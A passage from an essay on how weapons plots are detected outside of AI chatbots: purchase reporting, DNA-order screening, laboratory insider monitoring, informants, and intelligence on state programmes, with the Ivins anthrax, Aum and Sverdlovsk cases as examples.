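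Purchases are visible whichever AI model an attacker used. An intelligence service found the man making ricin in Cologne through his online purchases. European Union law requires sellers to report suspicious purchases of certain ingredients for explosives within 24 hours. Companies that make DNA can report suspicious orders as well as refuse them, which is useful because a customer they turn away may try another supplier.

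Laboratories have to watch for insiders. The United States requires background checks on people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, but a check before hiring reveals little about someone who becomes violent years later. Records of who enters at night and what is taken from the freezer can help, and so can colleagues who feel able to raise concerns about a respected scientist. Investigators in the anthrax case examined Bruce Ivins's late hours in the laboratory only after the letters had killed people.

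Directed groups leave traces in bank transfers, travel and recruitment. Informants inside a group can reveal intentions that would not be clear from its requests to a chatbot. Neighbours of a secret workshop may also notice something and complain, but the authorities have to follow up. The Japanese police failed to do this properly with Aum.

To detect state programmes without treaty inspections, governments depend on intelligence agencies, defectors, and scientists who know what other laboratories in their field are doing. Doctors who track unusual outbreaks can sometimes expose a programme that everyone else has missed, as the study of the Sverdlovsk victims eventually helped to do, but only after people have died.
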